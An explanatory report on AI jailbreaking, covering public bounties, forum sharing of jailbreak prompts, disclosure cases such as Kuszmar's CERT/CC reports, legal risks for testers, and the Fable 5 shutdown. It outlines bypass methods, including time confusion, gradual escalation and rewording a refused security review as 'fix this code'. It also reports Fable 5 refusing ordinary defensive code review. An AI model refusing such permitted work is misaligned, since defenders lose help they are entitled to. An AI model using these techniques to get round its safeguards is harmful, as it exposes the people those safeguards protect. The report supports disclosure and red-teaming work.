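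Open contests still exist. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched one in August 2026 with a $100,000 prize pool and promised in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that "anyone who can type can play". In October Gray Swan presented its $300,000 challenge as a search for the next generation of red teamers and said its redesigned platform was more accessible to people of all backgrounds. Both contests, however, are about manipulating agents. The public can still attack many systems for money, but it is seldom officially invited to attack the classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects on a company's best model.

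For those subjects, difficulty probably explains more than the entry rules do. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs had permission, pay and experience, and they still found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Few amateurs would probably have done better if Anthropic had let them in. For most other subjects, the case that stronger defences are shutting amateurs out is much weaker, since an expert could still break a well-defended model in ten minutes in late 2025, and a cheap automated attacker got hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5 in 2026.

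A developer needs to hear from the amateur who can break its model, even if most can't. Only one of the 339 people in the February 2025 challenge passed every level with a universal jailbreak. A bounty that screens applicants by experience makes the group of testers smaller and more alike. That might be sensible for a model that could help with a biological weapon, since every tester may learn how to break the model. But if such a bounty ends without a winner, the result applies only to the kind of people the company thought to invite.

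## How do they share what they learn, and what happens when they report it?

A person who finds a jailbreak can post it, report it to the developer or keep it private. The rules of a bounty may forbid entrants to post what they find. Outside bounties, finders decide for themselves, and many post their jailbreaks.

### Who posts the prompts

The most detailed record of how people share jailbreaks covers ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels.

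Jailbreak Chat was a website where visitors voted on which prompts worked. Its founder was Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. Metz (2023) profiled him in an article about people who found getting round ChatGPT's restrictions "like a video game".

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Another 28 accounts shared and refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

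By these figures, the 28 regulars, about 3.5% of the accounts, produced roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The 632 accounts that posted only once contributed more than twice as many in total, unless many of their prompts were duplicates. Shen and colleagues infer that amateurs do most of the sharing. They may be right, but it's impossible to tell from a single post what someone does for a living, and a cautious professional might open a new account each time. The study also included very little from Twitter, where one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said the active core was.

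Most prompts didn't spread widely. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, nine in ten of which were small. On average, only two accounts shared each small family, over about 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each of the 11 largest, over 208 days. The researchers think that people copy and modify a prompt once it has proved effective, and that the others soon disappear.

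A new family of jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about three weeks later. But from September 2023, more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks were on websites, where users had begun to package a prompt with a model. Using one of these packages requires no skill at jailbreaking.

Some people deliberately slowed the spread. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking each other not to post the prompts publicly in case somebody detected them. These users wanted to prevent a fix, unlike security researchers, who keep flaws quiet for a while to give the developer time to fix them.

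### Prompts and observations

Jailbreakers also share observations about how models behave. When Walls posted that two copies of GPT-4o had talked each other into "woo slop", readers learned something about the model, but they couldn't paste his remark into a chat window and get a forbidden answer. A working prompt, by contrast, can succeed for someone who has no idea why it works, but it is useless to that person once the developer has blocked it.

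Observations take more skill to exploit than specific prompts, but they probably last longer, like the broad strategies that Inie and colleagues described. They may also be more useful to a developer. A company can check a reported prompt in seconds, but blocking it does little about other prompts that rely on the same weakness.

Plenty of material falls between these two extremes. Researchers publish general techniques, as Microsoft's did with gradual escalation, and a good course can turn an observation into something a beginner can follow. David McCarthy, who teaches jailbreaking, also runs a group of almost 9,000 people who exchange and discuss techniques, according to *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima that draws on interviews in the *Guardian*. People who post techniques in such groups can't choose which members read them. According to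 LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, which draws on the same interviews, some members care about safety, others are curious or resent the filters, and a few have much darker reasons.

Academic researchers read the forums too. Shen and colleagues released all 1,405 jailbreaks they had collected and promised updates twice a year. Yu and others, who also ran the experiment with 92 participants, catalogued existing jailbreaks in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) and built a prototype that writes new ones automatically. A prompt that someone wrote for fun may therefore end up in a dataset, a safety test and attack software, but its writer seldom gets credit. Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided identifying anyone, which protects the people who posted but also denies them credit. Contest entrants are in a similar position when organisers release their attempts as data, although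 winners are named on a leaderboard.

### When the largest forum closed

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum that had grown from 12,800 members in 2023 to more than 229,000. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the notice on the page cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with Reddit's normal operation, and that at least one observer complained that the moderators had received no warning. Some users guessed that their prompts might have caused trouble for Reddit's deals to sell data to AI companies, but nobody has produced evidence for this.

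The same week, Pliny noticed that X, formerly Twitter, would change its terms of service on 15 January 2026. The new terms would forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and X could close the account of anyone who broke this rule. X offers its users the chatbot Grok, so someone who tests Grok and posts the results on X could lose access to both the model and their audience.

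Two decisions in one month are weak evidence of coordination, though PiunikaWeb thought they looked like "a coordinated effort from major platforms" and added that GitHub was removing repositories. X was also rewriting its terms for an unrelated reason, to defend its trademarks against a startup that wanted to revive the Twitter name.

After the ban, many of the forum's users moved to Discord servers, and others put their prompts on decentralised platforms that no single company can close. On 20 December somebody registered a web address for a new forum of the same name, according to URLert, a service that catalogues websites. The new forum runs on Lemmy, free software that anyone can install.

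Closing a public forum probably stops some casual copying, because fewer people come across the prompts. It also makes the prompts harder to find for developers and researchers, who could read the Reddit forum freely but need an invitation to join many Discord servers. Shen and colleagues had found people on Discord trying to keep prompts from spreading.

### Does publishing a jailbreak get it fixed?

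People who publish jailbreaks usually argue that companies fix flaws that embarrass them, and that the public should know how well the safeguards work. *Time* reported that Pliny began publishing after companies ignored his private warnings. If so, their silence helped make him their best-known critic, though he also objects to the safeguards on principle and might have gone public anyway.

xAI removed Grok 3's instruction about Musk and Trump as soon as people pointed it out, but that only required deleting a sentence. For jailbreaks, the most useful evidence comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues. They tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, using 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted.

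| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The jailbreak prompts worked about as well in June as in March, even though many were on public websites where OpenAI could have found them. One of the five most effective had been online for over 240 days. By November most had stopped working. OpenAI had not announced a safeguard against them, but when the researchers added a blocked prompt to the question "what is 1 + 1", the model refused to answer. It had apparently come to recognise the prompts themselves, which would also explain why using a jailbreak now worked less well than asking a question plainly.

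This partly supports the case for publication. OpenAI could hardly have trained a model to recognise prompts it had never seen, but it would have seen them in its users' chats even if nobody had posted them. The fix was also easy to get around. When the researchers made small random changes to the wording, the best prompt's success rate went back up from 48% to 86%.

Publishing a jailbreak can be riskier than publishing an ordinary software bug, even after a repair. A software company can usually fix a bug, and publishing the details afterwards does little harm to customers who have installed the update. An AI developer may only manage to block the known wording. Publishing then gives other people a good starting point for a new version of the jailbreak, but waiting for a complete repair could take years.

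Jailbreaks also carry over from one company's model to another's. In the same study, the best of the prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of four models from other developers. That figure needs caution because one of the four, Databricks' Dolly, answered 86% of the questions without any jailbreak. Still, someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI, waits for the fix and then publishes may expose three or four other companies that don't know about it.

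It is hard to tell how much harm this does. Many of the test questions were fairly mild, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of those about political lobbying without a jailbreak. It answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. Criminals have also used jailbreak prompts in underground services, according to research that Shen and colleagues cite, but it is unclear whether they needed the public forums to find them.

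Imitation is easier to see when the stakes are low. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) describes a developer who turned Chipotle's ordering chatbot into a coding assistant. The developer then published a playbook for doing the same with other companies' chatbots, and the project went viral. The main cost of copying it falls on the company that pays for the computing. A playbook for getting past safeguards on biology would spread the same way, with much worse results.

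The argument for publishing is strongest for observations, and for flaws that a developer has ignored despite having a fair chance to fix them. It is weakest for a working prompt that gets a model to discuss a dangerous subject, because readers gain little from seeing the prompt itself. Even Pliny, who generally favours openness, withheld a technique in July 2026.

### Dave Kuszmar tries to tell someone

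Reporting a jailbreak privately can be harder than it sounds. In November 2024, according to SC Media, researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The German technology site Heise says he found it by chance while studying how the model makes decisions. He noticed that ChatGPT could no longer identify the current year, and discovered that this could weaken its refusals on subjects such as weapons and malware.

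OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. He also approached the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cyber defence agency) and other government agencies. None of them helped. "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death," he told the security news site BleepingComputer, in an interview that DigitPatrox republished.

In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf and got no reply. The journalists then pointed him to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that need to fix them. A finder files a report through its online system, VINCE, and CERT/CC contacts the companies, tries to reproduce the problem and eventually publishes a note. CISA, which Kuszmar had already contacted, sponsors this work, but apparently nobody there had referred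 him to CERT/CC.

After that, the process moved faster. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed their message and displayed a notice that it broke the usage policy, but the model still answered it. One version of the attack didn't require the user to log in.

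An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and wrote that the company was "constantly working" to make its models more robust. CERT/CC recorded in its note that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but did not explain how. The note gave a fairly detailed account of the general method and why it worked, but did not include a prompt.

### A flaw in everybody's product

Kuszmar's next finding was harder to report because it affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Another finder, Jacob Liddle, had reported a different jailbreak that worked on seven of them. Each jailbreak used nearly identical wording across the services. CERT/CC covered both in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It considered each one low in severity on its own, but thought a weakness common to so many products made large-scale misuse more likely.

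CERT/CC gave the companies between 17 and 50 days' warning before it published its note on 25 April 2025. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The note's list of vendors includes a statement only from DeepSeek, although according to the text above the list, various companies had sent statements and changed their services.

In its reply, DeepSeek thanked the finders, said the model had made up some supposedly leaked internal details, and called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's design. CERT/CC therefore marked DeepSeek as "Not Affected", even though the same note listed its chatbot among those the jailbreaks worked on.

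That odd result comes partly from using a system designed for software. A normal report identifies a defect in a product, and the vendor either confirms or denies it. DeepSeek did not deny that its model could produce forbidden answers, but it seems to have regarded this as an expected failing of language models that it would keep reducing, much as Anthropic expects its own safeguards to give way eventually. A developer can hold that view sincerely, but it also gives them a reason to treat any particular report as nothing new.

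Kuszmar was more alarmed a year later. In July 2026 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his article *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), about several weaknesses he had found in nearly all the major language models. He called for companies to slow down the deployment of these models, be more open about how the models work and support large-scale research into their safety.

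The article opens with a scene, reprinted by AInauten News (2026), in which Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, play the video game Fortnite with an AI version of Darth Vader. The character soon explains how to count cards at blackjack and how to make napalm. Reporting is more complicated when a chatbot is part of somebody else's product, because the finder may have to report the flaw to the company that made the product, the company that supplied the model, or both.

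### Who gets an answer

Kuszmar needed several weeks, a news site and a coordination centre to get through to one developer. His case may be unusual, since journalists have little reason to write about a finder who gets a helpful reply to an email the next day. But others have had similar trouble. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, a website where people share prompts. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, which developed the open model Vicuna, had formally acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

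Valen Tagliabue, who trained in psychology, has had an easier time. He reports his successful jailbreaks privately to the developer, according to LiFO, and To Vima says he spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic on Claude. Someone in his position already has contacts at the company and a reputation there for reports worth reading.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe talking with others who test AI systems about their experiences. Connections came up repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes for researchers, and that people without contacts might never hear back. Part of the cause may be a backlog, since companies had assigned few staff to reading applications.

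These impressions came from informal discussions, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the sample was skewed towards people who had gone ahead with safety research despite the obstacles. An amateur with no publications or contacts would presumably do worse than the researchers they spoke to, but nobody has measured how often developers answer strangers.

### What a bounty covers, and what it costs

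In early 2024 several leading developers had bug bounties, but these mostly covered conventional security problems, such as getting into another person's account, and excluded jailbreaks. If OpenAI's main bounty still excluded them in late 2024, the referral to Bugcrowd would have sent Kuszmar to a form meant for other kinds of flaws.

Developers have since created bounties specifically for jailbreaks, but each covers a small area. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty both covered only biology. Narrow jailbreaks don't qualify for the main prize in either, and neither do jailbreaks that get a chatbot to help with fraud or produce the sort of stereotypes that Gollo and Pakzad found in GPT-4. The most common discoveries therefore earn nothing, so their finders have little financial reason to keep quiet about them.

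Those who do qualify have to keep their findings secret. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, that secrecy has an end date, usually about 90 days after the report. Anthropic's biology programme bars anyone from publishing without consent, however long ago they reported the finding.

There is a reasonable argument for this secrecy, because a fix may cover only the reported wording. The details of an old biology jailbreak could then help someone build a new one, and few people would benefit enough from a public account to justify that risk. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fix worked, and it could keep other developers from learning about the jailbreak. If Kuszmar had found his second jailbreak in a programme with terms like these, he would presumably have needed one company's permission to warn the other seven.

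### Can a company sue you for a jailbreak?

People who test without an invitation usually break a contract. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited jailbreaking or bypassing safeguards, with no clear exception for people who do it to improve safety. A company can close the tester's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and in principle it can also sue.

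Closed accounts are the more realistic danger. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Enforcement was often lax at OpenAI and strictest at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account several times while testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted pictures. Each new account cost him money, and the company blocked his earlier credit cards and email addresses. Southen later became a co-author of Longpre and colleagues.

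Midjourney's terms also included an unusually blunt warning to customers whose copyright infringement costs it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A threat can have an effect even if it is never carried out. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers delay their work, choose milder subjects or show their results only to close contacts. This probably weakens the research, because people become most reluctant to examine the most dangerous failures.

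Two American laws could add to the contract problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. A company might argue that a jailbreak exceeds the access it gave a customer. But the customer has usually logged in with a valid account and typed into the box provided, so it is hard to predict how a court would apply the law. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is complicated.

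The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Legislators wrote it with things like copy protection in mind, and whether a chatbot's refusal counts as such a measure is also uncertain. If it does, people who wilfully violate the section for financial gain, such as by selling jailbreaks or lessons in how to write them, could face criminal charges.

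When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the newspaper supported its case with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In early 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, partly by alleging that the *Times* had hacked OpenAI's products to get those examples. Unlike the *Times*, most hobbyists couldn't afford lawyers to answer such an allegation.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has offered some protection from prosecution by telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, while taking care to avoid harm. That definition fits a professional with a written plan better than someone who breaks models for fun, and it is unclear whether every jailbreak involves a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from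 suing, or make it legal to generate illegal material, such as certain images.

### The Copyright Office says no

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI systems. The office considers such requests every three years and had previously exempted security researchers. Supporters wanted the exemption to also cover research into other kinds of harmful output.

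The office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that the problems researchers had described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from closing someone's account.

The decision disappointed researchers, but the reasoning behind it was partly good news for them. The office looked for evidence that section 1201 was holding back AI research and was not convinced it had found any. That doesn't guarantee that a court would reject a claim under the law, so a nervous researcher might still have preferred an explicit exemption. But it does suggest that the restrictions in the terms of service are the obstacle most worth removing, and only the companies or new legislation can remove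 them.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues had already asked the companies to voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their models and not to suspend those people's accounts. They asked for both promises because someone protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without an account.

The first promise is a legal safe harbour. A developer would agree not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the testing as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid such work. In return, the tester would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. The promise would cover any behaviour the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

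The researchers cared most about who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta already offered limited safe harbours for security research, but reserved the right to judge good faith at their "final and sole discretion". A tester who had embarrassed the company would have to trust it to be fair. Under the proposal, testers could justify their conduct in court instead.

The second promise is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer would try not to suspend people for honest research and would reinstate them if it did. This is harder to arrange because a chat about making a weapon looks much the same whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Alternatively, the developer could run a transparent appeals process for people it has suspended.

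One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. This objection is fairly weak against the legal promise, which depends on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Someone who used a jailbreak to write malware and attack a company would have broken the rules and would get no protection. The technical promise is more vulnerable, because a company that delays suspending an account while it investigates may give a real attacker more time.

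Advance approval also has a drawback for amateurs. Universities would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved, so they would have good reason to prefer their own staff and students. Longpre and colleagues wanted to prevent companies from favouring people they knew, but universities could show the same favouritism. A university seems unlikely to vouch for Pliny, whose real name it might not know. An appeals process would help such people more, although they would still have to follow the disclosure rules, and many of them like to post a jailbreak the night they find it.

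### What has changed since

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real concession, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" gives little assurance to a lawyer or warehouse worker who tests models in their spare time.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group further proposed, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. They also asked developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security and protect the people who report through them, and proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect. Kuszmar's second jailbreak shows why such a centre might be needed. CERT/CC did much of this coordination for him,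 but it used a system built for software, and one of the companies heard about the problem a month after most of the others.

Progress since then has been uneven. Developers now give some testers explicit permission to attack a model through bounties, but the developers choose the subjects and terms. Anthropic has also opened a new programme for reporting jailbreaks. X, by contrast, added a ban on jailbreaking to its terms. An independent tester who works on several companies' models still has to read each company's rules separately, because a test that one company welcomes may lead another to close the tester's account.

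## Who decides whether a claimed jailbreak is serious?

The developer usually judges how much harm a posted or reported jailbreak could do, but the finder or a government may disagree. In June 2026 all three disagreed over Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards against computer attacks had mostly held in the bounty before launch. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version for vetted organisations that had fewer safeguards, and by Friday night no customer could use either.

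### Pliny's claim

On 10 June Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic replied that he hadn't broken its safety systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined his examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

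Pliny could easily have mistaken which model he had jailbroken. When Fable 5's classifiers block a question, Opus 4.8 answers instead. If that happened to Pliny, he had jailbroken a model with lighter protection. Only Anthropic had the records to check, so everyone else had to rely on its account.

The two sides were also using different definitions. Anthropic accepted that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and called this a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Many people would call that a jailbreak, but Anthropic reserved the word for something that also defeats the classifiers and gives real help with, say, a biological weapon or a sophisticated computer attack. The stricter definition is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it also let the company answer "not a jailbreak" to a claim that was partly true.

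### A call about something else

Amazon researchers who were testing Fable 5 the same week found a way to get information that its safeguards were meant to withhold, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

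Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to hurt the company. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details, according to the source. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls.

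Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

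Axios, Fortune and Anthropic all trace the shutdown decision to Amazon, although Pliny's claim had drawn the headlines and the bounty platform 0DIN blamed his post. Pliny may also have contributed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials were alarmed by Amazon's findings and those of "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it doesn't name.

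Amazon had advantages that had little to do with the quality of its jailbreak. Its chief executive was already speaking with the White House by phone, and its researchers had written a report. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government, which nobody would have said about an anonymous account on X. However, hardly anyone outside the companies and the government could read Amazon's report, whereas Pliny's screenshots were public.

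### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris was one outsider who did read the paper. She founded Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for handling reports of software flaws, and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic had sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked three Claude models to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked for the code to be fixed instead, Fable 5 fixed it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

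Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. People who maintain software have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, and she thought a model that couldn't help with this would be little use to them. She believed Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She also expected foreign and open models, which American export controls can't restrict, to match Fable 5 within months.

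But the same request can help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so somebody could use it to look for weaknesses in other people's software. A script that tests a repair may also try to trigger the original flaw, which makes it hard to distinguish from a demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic's description of Amazon's results became slightly less reassuring over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The rules it later published for Fable 5 list developing exploits among the activities it wants to block. At least one of Amazon's results therefore belonged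 to a category that Anthropic considers high-risk.

It was still an easy example of that category. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 found. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but other people can use the same models, so publishing a false result would have been risky.

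Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said they already used other models for such work. The letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but it doesn't help establish what Amazon found, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

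Zvi Mowshowitz went further than most commentators, arguing in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that this was "the system working as intended", not a jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's refusal of the first version of the request. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Both views are defensible, because a bypass can be real even if its results are harmless.

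### The government's case

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", which is very different from what Moussouris read.

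The officials had a better argument than Amazon's examples suggest. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws that no other model can. If a simple rewording gets past the safeguards on easy code, it might do the same on difficult code. Amazon's easy examples don't show whether it would, and neither does GPT-5.5's success on them. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as threats because they fell short of Mythos, which implies that the same bypass matters more on a stronger model.

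The obvious test was to try the rewording on harder code and see whether Fable 5 found anything that weaker models missed, but that would have taken longer than 90 minutes. Officials had to choose between leaving the model available during the test and withdrawing it first. If they really believed that it could become a weapon, withdrawing it first was not absurd.

The government may have had other information. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the site that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

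Distrust probably mattered as well. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. Officials were also unhappy that so many organisations had access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release, and that fixing or pausing the model would have avoided the order. The administration also objected to the reviewer's politics. Kahn quotes an Axios report that it saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

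Anthropic thought it had done what the government wanted. A person close to the company told Freifeld that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. But The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that an executive order had recently called for security reviews of such models, and that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the review process existed.

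Anthropic mainly objected to the standard. No developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the company argued that withdrawing a model whenever somebody found one would halt nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to withdraw models. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that officials should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

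Whether Lutnick had that power is disputed. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found a plausible legal basis for controlling exports of a model's weights, which someone would need to run a copy. He was much less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners using American software remotely. A specialist at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Members of the House of Representatives questioned the order in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, and Senator Mark Warner called for Congress to set up a transparent process for testing and approving models. No court ruled on the matter before the controls ended.

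### How the model came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In August the programmer Willison posted a notice that Anthropic had written for Claude, whose training data ended before these events. The notice records one suspension, from 12 June to 1 July.

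The model returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it does so more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", which was wrong at least for the specific technique, but she correctly predicted that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders.

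Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised designated agencies wider early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It still insisted that Amazon's finding had involved only routine defensive work, so the two sides settled without agreeing on how serious the jailbreak was.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

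Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common scale. In July it published an early draft of one for computer attacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Applied to what is publicly known about the Amazon finding, the axes give something like this.

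| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if weaker models do as well |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low to middling: several flaws, but one type of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack | Middling: a plain request, then several manual steps |
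| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain it | Full marks, since the press reported it |

If the first row, capability gain, is zero, the assessor ignores the other rows and rates the finding CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. On Anthropic's evidence, a jailbreak that led to all of a model's customers losing access for more than two weeks would have received this rating, the lowest possible.

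An official who distrusted that evidence could reach a different answer without changing the rules. If the technique gave attackers even a small advantage over other tools, the assessor would have to count the other three axes too, including full marks for discoverability, and the total would rise quickly. The draft also lets an assessor raise the final level, but never lower it, for reasons that include the lack of a near-term fix. Moussouris had argued that there was no meaningful fix. She meant this as a reason to leave the model alone, but under the draft it could support a higher rating.

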